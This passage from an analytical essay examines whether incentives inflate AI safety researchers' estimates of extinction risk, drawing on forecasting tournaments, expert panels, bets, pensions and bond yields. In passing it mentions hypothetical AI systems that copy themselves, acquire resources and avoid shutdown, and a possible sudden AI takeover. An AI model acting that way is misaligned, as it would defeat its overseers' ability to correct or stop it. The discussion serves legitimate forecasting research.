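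Different AGI timelines explain only a little of the gap between superforecasters and AI experts. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the chance of extinction by 2100 if AGI arrives by 2070. The superforecasters who answered put it at 1%, up from 0.225% without that condition, and the AI experts put it at 6%, up from 2%. The condition reduced the ratio between the groups' estimates only from about nine to six. Extending the deadline to 2200 reduced it more, with the superforecasters at 3% and the experts at 7%.

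Superforecasters still thought AI deserved attention despite their low estimates of the risk. When the organisers asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the threats, both groups gave AI the largest share. After the tournament, the superforecasters put nuclear weapons first only when dividing $50 billion in an imaginary world that had spent nothing on any of the threats. The safety field might therefore still find donors if it accepted an estimate of 0.38%, which weakens its financial motive for insisting on a higher one.

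Sceptics can point out that the participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts also gave lower estimates of the risk. The top fifth of AI experts on this measure had a median of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, below the median for all superforecasters, but that group was only five people. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, also noted that superforecasters did well at this task because they were good at predicting one another. They are a fairly small social group and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together.

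Karger and colleagues found something closer to evidence of motivated reasoning. The people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future, and they overestimated how worried other participants were about the long run. The researchers' explanation is that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when they had less risk of being embarrassingly wrong.

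This pattern fits one of Zhang's conditions for motivated reasoning, which is that people rarely find out whether they were right. But someone who thinks the danger will come from AI systems that don't exist yet would also give ordinary forecasts for the next few years and extreme ones for 2100. And people who work with worried colleagues could easily overestimate how worried everyone else is, even if they have no financial incentive to.

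### The forecasts that have come due

By mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute knew the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what happened in AI.

| Result | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
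| Best score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Best score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Experts and superforecasters both expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. The experts expected an AI to win olympiad gold in 2030, and the superforecasters expected it in 2035.

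These results count against the inflation charge as it applies to timelines. If the experts had been exaggerating how fast AI was improving, their forecasts of progress by 2025 should have been too high, but they were too low. This isn't conclusive, because without incentives the forecasts might have been even lower. Many of these experts also did not work on AI safety, so the results are weaker evidence about people who do.

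All four results favour the experts' view of AI progress over the superforecasters' view. The ratio of the averages, about 2.5 to 1, is probably a better guide to the strength of this evidence than the product of the four ratios in the table, about 65 to 1. Multiplying the ratios assumes that the results were independent, but the rapid improvement of language models contributed to all of them.

Luck may also have played a part in experts' forecasts being closer than superforecasters' on AI. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, but in climate technology this made them less accurate. They expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million.

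Across all 38 questions, experts forecasting in their own subject were about as accurate as superforecasters. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but the typical individual in either group was less accurate than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Forecasters' accuracy on these questions was also almost uncorrelated with their estimates of the long-run risks. The tournament therefore offers no support for trusting the superforecasters' 0.38% on the grounds that they forecast better, or the experts' 3% on the grounds that they understand AI better.

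More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have said that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% probability and superforecasters 1%, so if he does, it will considerably strengthen the case for the experts' view of AI progress. But Bostrom's statement would not show how dangerous AGI is, and it would be the opinion of one of the safety field's founders.

### Eight weeks with the other side

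Some readers of the tournament's results, including Scott Alexander, suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI and had too little time to absorb them. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a follow-up in April and May 2023 that partly tested this. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why.

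The institute recruited 11 sceptics from the tournament who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1%, nine of them superforecasters. It also recruited 11 people whom it expected to put the risk of an existential catastrophe above 10%. These were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended some of them. Because the institute chose people because they disagreed, the gap between the two groups doesn't show how common either view is.

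The sceptics and the worried participants forecast the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Pairs from opposite sides met by video every two weeks and summarised each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. By the end, each side could state the other's best arguments much as the other side did.

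The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Misunderstanding the arguments is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the gap. The worried participants' own final estimates ranged from 2.4% to 55%.

Six of the 11 worried participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take the danger seriously after OpenAI released GPT-4. One of them went from 60% to 30%. People determined to keep their estimates high could have ignored this news or argued that the response was inadequate.

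The report used aliases, so participants could revise their estimates without public embarrassment. But the organisers had recruited the worried group partly for its ability to present the worried view clearly, which might have given its members a mild reason to keep defending it.

### What would change their minds

The participants and organisers collected about 250 ideas for questions that might move one side towards the other and would be answered by 2030. They tested 33 of these, asking participants to estimate how likely a "yes" was and how high they would put the risk by 2100 if the answer were yes.

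One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would worry the sceptics, who distrusted theoretical arguments but said they would respond to demonstrations. If no group found this, the worried group would be reassured, because years of progress would have passed without these abilities appearing.

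Even this question would not bring the two sides much closer. The typical pair of opponents differed by 22.7 percentage points, and by the report's calculation they would still differ by about 21.5 points on average after learning the answer, about 5% less. Several surprising answers at once might move people further, but the organisers did not ask about that.

Rosenberg and colleagues give an example of how much a fairly informative question could change one person's estimate. Someone who starts at 25% thinks there is a 20% chance of a reassuring answer, which would lower their estimate to 6.2%. Any other answer would raise it to 29.7%. A different question might move a sceptic from 1% to either 3.4% or 0.4%. Whatever the answers, the first person's estimate would remain higher than the sceptic's.

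A sceptic whose estimate is 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that it will rise to 1%, so expecting only a small change is not a sign of stubbornness.

Sceptics would mostly respond to news of lethal technologies or of AI systems harmfully seeking power, while the worried group cared more about whether alignment research was succeeding. Neither side cared much about the economic effects of AI or progress in many of its abilities. This is one reason the 2025 results, which concerned progress, could not settle the argument about extinction.

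For both the sceptics and the worried group, one of the most informative questions was whether people like them would have changed their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is that people expect trusted peers to change their minds only in response to important news, but they don't rule out social pressure. Either way, this is evidence that people defer to their peers, and it applies equally to both groups.

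### A gap that needs no incentive

A gap as large as the one between 20% and 0.12% can be explained without incentives. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would surpass people in more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100. They disagreed about how soon AI would be far better than people at everything, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

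The invented figures below show how modest disagreements on these four matters can produce the whole gap. Each probability is conditional on the previous steps having happened.

| Step | Worried participant | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| AI is far beyond people in every field by 2100 | 80% | 30% |
| It develops goals that could lead to extinction | 60% | 10% |
| It is capable of wiping out humanity | 70% | 20% |
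| Society fails to stop it | 60% | 20% |
| All four happen | 20% | 0.12% |

The two people's estimates differ by at most a factor of six on any step, but their final estimates differ by a factor of almost 170.

People who start from different base rates would give different estimates. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from what happened when humans, a more intelligent species, reached new continents and many large mammals died out. Both observations are accurate, and each group could find its own more relevant without a financial incentive.

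Timing accounts for much of the disagreement. When the organisers extended the question to the next 1,000 years and to outcomes such as the loss of half the population or widespread misery, the worried group put the risk from AI at 40% and the sceptics at 30%. The worried group's median date for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, compared with 2450 for the sceptics.

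Experts disagree in a similar way about questions where survival is not at stake. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, found that experts' forecasts differ mainly because they hold different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to an economy, and less because they disagree about how quickly AI will improve. This seems to be an ordinary kind of disagreement about a technology nobody has seen.

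Incentives could still influence which base rate a person finds convincing. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary suggested checking whether the worried group, which gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, trusts such arguments on most subjects or only on AI. If its members trust them generally, the difference between the groups is one of outlook, but if they trust them only on AI, they may be protecting an idea they are attached to. The institute has said it would like to study whether the difference appears in other debates.

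Another reader thought worried people relied on long arguments because they were predicting a break with the past, while sceptics could point to the historical record. A third agreed but was not reassured, since long arguments about the future are usually wrong. This reader also thought the two sides had unequal stakes. If AI safety researchers are right, they are among the most important people in history, whereas a superforecaster would lose little by raising a forecast from 0.1% to 2% or 3%. That motive of status and meaning would affect even unpaid volunteers.

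### The expert panel

In its newest project, the institute asks similar questions of more people. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a monthly survey of 339 experts that ties their pay to their accuracy. The experts include highly cited computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

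In the first three rounds, the differences between the four kinds of expert were small and rarely statistically significant. If employers strongly influenced people's forecasts of AI progress, company staff should have differed more from economists. But these rounds mainly covered what AI would be able to do and how widely people would use it, and the four categories don't separate people who work on AI safety from their colleagues. Also, only 57 of the 1,640 people on the industry list joined the panel, so they may not be typical. The institute adjusts for this, but only for characteristics it can observe.

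Panel members have continued to underestimate how fast AI improves. In the late 2025 round, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, AI systems outpaced most forecasters' near-term expectations on tests. In spring 2026, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR reported that an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours.

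Superforecasters now expect slightly faster AI progress than experts do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median dates for AGI of 2047 among superforecasters and 2050 among experts, assuming AGI arrives this century. The panel's demanding definition requires AI to outperform a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation at a reasonable cost. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, superforecasters also raised their expectations of AI's effect on society by about twice as much as experts did.

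This is some of the better evidence against the charge that the specialists' expectations came from their incentives. Superforecasters are not paid to worry about AI, and as evidence has accumulated they have come to share the experts' view of its progress, or even go further. But this doesn't show that the safety field's best-known forecasters are right, because Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians are still more than a decade earlier than the panel's, though their definitions differ.

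The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports lower estimates of catastrophe than AI experts gave in the 2022 tournament. Its median expert put the chance of AI killing more than 10% of people by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow up to 2030, and at 10% if it is rapid. The 2022 experts gave 12% without assuming either. The 2026 panel includes economists and policy specialists, so part of the difference probably comes from who took part. If the 2022 group contained more people who were already worried, this would be another selection effect.

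Experts and superforecasters also agree fairly closely about smaller disasters. Experts see a 62% chance, and superforecasters a 70% chance, that AI will cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050. The institute gives a single median for all the experts on these questions, so readers can't compare the estimates of company staff, academics and policy specialists.

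The panel could become a good test of the inflation charge. The institute records members' employers when they join, plans to run the panel for at least three years, and will repeat earlier questions from the second year. If it also recorded who works on AI safety, it could compare people's estimates before and after they moved into the field. Only a few of the 339 experts are likely to make that move within three years, so a useful comparison would probably need a larger panel.

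## What changes in funding, bets and personal spending can show

Whatever leads a forecaster to choose AI safety work may also change their estimate. A funding shock that nobody in the field chose avoids this problem. The largest so far was FTX's collapse in November 2022.

### Losing FTX's money

In February 2022, FTX's Future Fund said it planned to give away at least $100 million that year, and perhaps as much as $1 billion, across several causes. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, and the grants stopped. The bankruptcy had nothing to do with AI, so it gave nobody a reason to think AI was more or less dangerous.

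The loss could have moved people's estimates in either direction. If salaries keep p(doom) high, people who lost their salaries should have become less worried. But having fewer donors also increases competition for those who remain, which could reward urgency. A critic would have to choose one prediction beforehand, or either result would seem to confirm the charge.

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT 19 days later confounded the comparison because it caused a significant increase in public attention to AI, as Andrews and Farboodi (2025) note in *Pricing Transformative AI*. AI researchers' views also changed around that time. In surveys by Grace's team, the median respondent in 2022 expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2060, while the median respondent in 2023 expected this by 2047. Few of these researchers can have depended on FTX, so a similar shift among safety researchers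 would not be evidence about the effect of money.

Kokotajlo and Lifland also gave earlier median dates for AGI after the collapse than before it. But those forecasts date from 2021 and January 2024, too far apart to isolate the effect of one month, and come from only two people.

A researcher could separate the two events, because everyone saw ChatGPT but FTX's collapse hurt some people more than others. Suppose, as an invented example, that the average p(doom) of the Future Fund's grantees rose from 20% to 23% over the following year, while that of other safety researchers rose from 20% to 27%. The second group's 7-point rise would then be the effect of ChatGPT, and the 4-point difference between the groups would be the effect of losing the money. The comparison would be imperfect, since Open Philanthropy paused most new longtermist commitments after the collapse, so its grantees were affected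 somewhat too. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison, and it would need estimates that people wrote down before November 2022.

Good Ventures' withdrawal from several areas in 2024 is a smaller test of the same kind, since it affected few people. It ended funding for some groups but not others on the same date, for reasons unrelated to their risk estimates.

### Bets on the end of the world

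An ordinary bet on extinction can't reward the person who predicts it, because nobody would be left to pay or collect. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky avoided this problem by agreeing that Caplan would pay $100 up front. Yudkowsky must pay him $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030.

How much the bet shows about Yudkowsky's beliefs depends on how much he prefers money now to money later. If he valued the two equally, he would expect to gain only if he thought the chance of doom by 2030 was above 50%. If he discounted later money by 2% a year, the threshold would be 35%, and at 5% a year it would be about 6%. The stake was also small, and he has said he made the bet partly to exploit Caplan's remarkable record of winning bets, since Caplan can win this one only if the world survives.

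People with moderate estimates would struggle to find anyone to bet with. Someone who sees a 10% chance of extinction within ten years, and values money equally at both dates, should promise to repay at most about $111 in ten years for $100 today (100/0.9). A sceptic could do better with ten-year inflation-adjusted US government bonds, which yielded 2.78% a year above inflation on 23 November 2026, according to the German market report *US-Anleihen* (2026). At that rate, $100 would grow to about $132. The absence of such bets is therefore poor evidence that people with a p(doom) of 10% are insincere.

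Bets about AI's abilities are easier to arrange, because both sides expect to be alive when the bet is settled. In 2025 a user of the Effective Altruism Forum offered to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines. In December 2024 Gary Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI, on whether AI will be able to do at least eight of ten difficult tasks by the end of 2027. Brundage will give $20,000 to charity if it can't, and Marcus will give $2,000 if it can. At those odds, Brundage should expect to come out ahead only if he is at least 91% confident that it will. His accepting them is strong evidence that he meant what he said about timelines, but the bet won't show whether such AI is dangerous.

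Willingness to bet is evidence against conscious exaggeration, but much weaker evidence against motivated reasoning, since someone who has sincerely talked themselves into a high estimate will bet on it too.

### Pensions

Someone worried about human extinction can bet on it without finding anyone to bet against. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, the economists whose essay on interest rates won one of Open Philanthropy's prizes, give the example of someone who thinks humanity has a 50% chance of being extinct next year. If that person borrows $10 at no interest, they expect to repay only $5. Saving less has the same effect, and people who can't get a bank loan can do it too.

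Nate Soares told The Atlantic in 2025 that he doesn't put money into his retirement account because he doesn't expect the world to be around. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, gave a similar reason and added that he expects everything to be automated by the time he could draw a pension, if people are still here. People who expect AI to make everyone rich also have little reason to save, so a lack of retirement savings doesn't by itself show that someone expects AI to kill them.

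There is good evidence that people who expect shorter lives plan differently. Chow and colleagues cite a study in Malawi which found that people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS therapy lengthened their life expectancy. Another study found that people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to around 60 years, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. A few papers found that during the Cold War, people who thought nuclear war was more likely saved less.

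The pension test works only for people with very high estimates of extinction risk. A 10% chance of extinction over 30 years lowers the expected return on a pension by about 0.35 percentage points a year, which is less than many funds charge in fees. A 50% chance lowers it by about 2.3 points, and a 90% chance by about 7.4. So a researcher with a p(doom) of 10% and an ordinary pension is consistent, while Soares's decision fits the near certainty of doom that MIRI expresses.

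Soares's choice also costs him less than resigning from a well-paid job would, because he can spend the money now and, on his salary, could start saving later if the world survived. Journalists have more reason to report on a researcher without a pension than one with, so a few interviews can't show what is typical. A survey of safety staff's p(doom) and the share of income they save would be more useful, especially if it included people of the same age and income outside the field.

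### Why interest rates should reveal short timelines

Some people have bet on AI through financial markets. Chow and colleagues report that Paul Christiano has written that he was short 30-year government bonds, so he would profit if their price fell. Bond prices fall when interest rates rise, and the three economists argued in January 2023 that rates would be much higher if investors expected transformative AI soon. They used "transformative AI" to mean AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

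Their argument is that expecting either extinction or great wealth makes people save less, which raises the real interest rate, the return lenders earn above inflation. Economists often write this as r = ρ + σg, where r is the real rate, ρ is how heavily people discount the future (including the chance of dying), σ is how strongly they prefer to spread their spending evenly over time, and g is economic growth. If ρ is 1% and σ is 1, growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%, while growth of 30%, which some forecasters think AI could cause, gives 31%.

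Chow and colleagues built a simple model in which transformative AI has a 15% chance of causing extinction and otherwise brings growth of 30% a year. The table gives the model's predicted rise in the 30-year real interest rate, compared with a world where nobody expects such AI.

| Chance of transformative AI | Predicted rise in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
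| 45% by 2043 | about 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13 points |

The actual rate in the United States was 1.6% at the end of 2022, and real rates had never risen above 5% in the data they used. They concluded that investors were decisively rejecting timelines of under ten years. People with short timelines were either wrong or ignoring a chance to make a great deal of money.

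The argument is a much better test of timelines than of p(doom). When the economists raised the chance that transformative AI causes extinction from 0% to 100%, the model's 30-year rate rose only from 5.8% to 6.3%. The result is stronger in Andrews and Farboodi's model, where extinction and unlimited wealth affect asset prices in exactly the same way because both make savings useless. Prices in that model therefore can't show which one investors expect.

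### Objections to the argument

Markets usually correct mistakes because someone profits from doing so. A reader commenting on *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, a companion essay by the same three economists, argued that no analyst is paid to work out whether the chance of the world ending is 1% or 10%. Someone who found that it was 10% could spend more, but one person's spending is too small to move interest rates. A trader who bet on rising rates would profit only if other investors came to agree in time for the trader to enjoy the money.

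Chow and colleagues accepted that the trade would fail if AI destroyed humanity overnight. They thought people who refused to bet for this reason had to believe both that a takeover would be very sudden and that investors would be slow to see it coming. This is a fair reply to people who expect years of warning, but Yudkowsky, for one, has long thought a sudden takeover likely.

Economists also disagree about whether AI would raise rates. If only a few people expected to benefit, everyone else would keep saving. The three economists answered that prices roughly reflect investors' views weighted by wealth, so the winners' wishes would dominate. But Caleb Maresca of New York University has built a model in which AI that automates most human labour raises growth from 2% to 11% and pushes the safe interest rate down to nearly zero, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could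 Lower Interest Rates* (2026). Maresca's earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), found that people racing to build up wealth before such AI arrives would push rates up. Because Maresca's models produce opposite results under different assumptions, a low interest rate is weaker evidence of long timelines than it first seemed.

### Bond yields since 2023

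The 30-year real rate has roughly doubled since Chow and colleagues wrote, from 1.6% in 2022 to 3.19% in November 2026. A rise is what one would expect if investors' timelines had shortened. But the rate is still far below the level of more than 8% that the model implies for very short timelines, which is 6.5 points above the 2022 rate.

Much of the rise probably has other causes. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar companies had issued almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August 2026, double the total for all of 2025 (Robertson, *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, 2026), and governments were borrowing heavily too. Borrowing to build data centres can raise interest rates even if lenders expect nothing unusual from AI. Robin Brooks, an economist who blames government deficits for the rise, pointed out that yields barely moved when investors sold AI shares in early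 November (Brooks, *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, 2026). But *The bond market now has an even bigger fear* (MarketWatch, 2026) reports that yields fell sharply during a similar sell-off in October, because investors bought government bonds for safety.

Strategists at the bank ING attributed about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, and about 70% of that fifth, or roughly 14% of the rise, to hopes of faster growth, according to Financial Express' *AI boom blamed for 20% of US bond yield surge*. Applying that share to the whole increase since 2022 is a stretch, but it gives about 0.2 percentage points, less than half of what the model predicts for a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2043.

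Andrews and Farboodi tried to exclude these other causes by studying the days around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields fell by more than 0.12 percentage points on average and stayed lower for at least 15 trading days. In their simple model, this means the releases led investors to expect slower growth, or a lower chance of either extinction or unlimited wealth. One possible explanation is that investors had expected even better models. The result is some evidence against the view that news of AI progress has been gradually persuading investors that timelines are short, though the study stops at the end of 2024.

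Bond traders have no stake in AI safety grants, so their scepticism is a useful comparison with the field's forecasts. It is weak evidence that the field's shortest timelines are too short, and almost no evidence about p(doom). A profitable trade also doesn't prove a forecaster right. A fund of long-term inflation-linked bonds would have lost about a third of its value from the rise in rates since 2022. Someone who bet against it because they expected AI to raise rates could have profited even if government deficits caused the rise and they were wrong about AI.

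### The study nobody seems to have run

The most direct test of the inflation charge is still the one proposed earlier for fellowship programmes, which would compare how estimates changed among successful applicants and among those who narrowly missed a place. Funders could run the same test on grant applicants.

The number of people needed depends on how much individual estimates jump around. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, each group needs about

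n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s/d)²

people, where d is the difference between the groups' average changes and s is the standard deviation of individual changes, a measure of how widely they vary. To detect a 5-point difference when s is 10 points, each group needs about 63 people. If s is 25 points, each needs about 392.

The larger number is probably more realistic, because newcomers at the Harvard event raised their estimates by an average of 12 points in one evening. To end with two groups of 392, the researchers would have to start with 1,120 people if 30% ignored the second survey. By one count, the whole field employed about that many people in 2025. No single organisation could supply enough participants, but the fellowships together expect at least 2,000 graduates in 2026 and reject far more applicants than they accept. A smaller effect would be much harder to detect, since a 2-point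 difference would require 392 people in each group even if s were only 10 points.

Researchers should also compare changes in odds. Moves from 1% to 6% and from 50% to 55% are both 5 percentage points, but the first multiplies the person's odds of doom by more than six and the second by about 1.2.

Funders could help separate the effect of pay from that of learning by drawing lots to decide which researchers get a one-year grant and which get a three-year grant for the same kind of work. Both groups would learn roughly the same amount, but those on one-year grants would have more reason to worry about pleasing the funder. The Swiss National Science Foundation already draws lots when reviewers can't choose between proposals.

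### Other tests

Several cheaper comparisons would each test part of the charge.

| Comparison | If incentives raise estimates | If they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Grant-funded and tenured researchers who know the subject equally well | Grant-funded researchers give higher figures | The two groups give similar figures |
| Signed and anonymous estimates from similar people | Signed figures are higher | Signed figures are the same, or lower if people soften their views in public |
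| People who leave the field for unrelated work | Estimates fall after they leave | Estimates change no more than those of people who stay |
| Safety staff and other experts on questions that resolve within a few years | Safety staff predict more harm or faster progress than occurs | Their errors fall on both sides, or match those of other experts |

Comparing signed with anonymous estimates could expose deliberate exaggeration but would miss motivated reasoning, because a person who has sincerely come to believe a high figure will also give it anonymously. Comparing people who leave would require dated answers from before they decided to go, since some will have left because they had already become less worried.

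Nobody appears to have completed any of these tests in 2025 or 2026. Field's 2025 survey included too few safety researchers to compare tenured with grant-funded ones. The Forecasting Research Institute scores its expert panel on questions that resolve soon, but hasn't published separate results for people who work on AI safety.

Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. If researchers paid each of the 1,120 people in the larger study $50 per survey, the rate AI Impacts paid, two rounds would cost $112,000, about half the prize money Open Philanthropy awarded in its 2023 essay contest.
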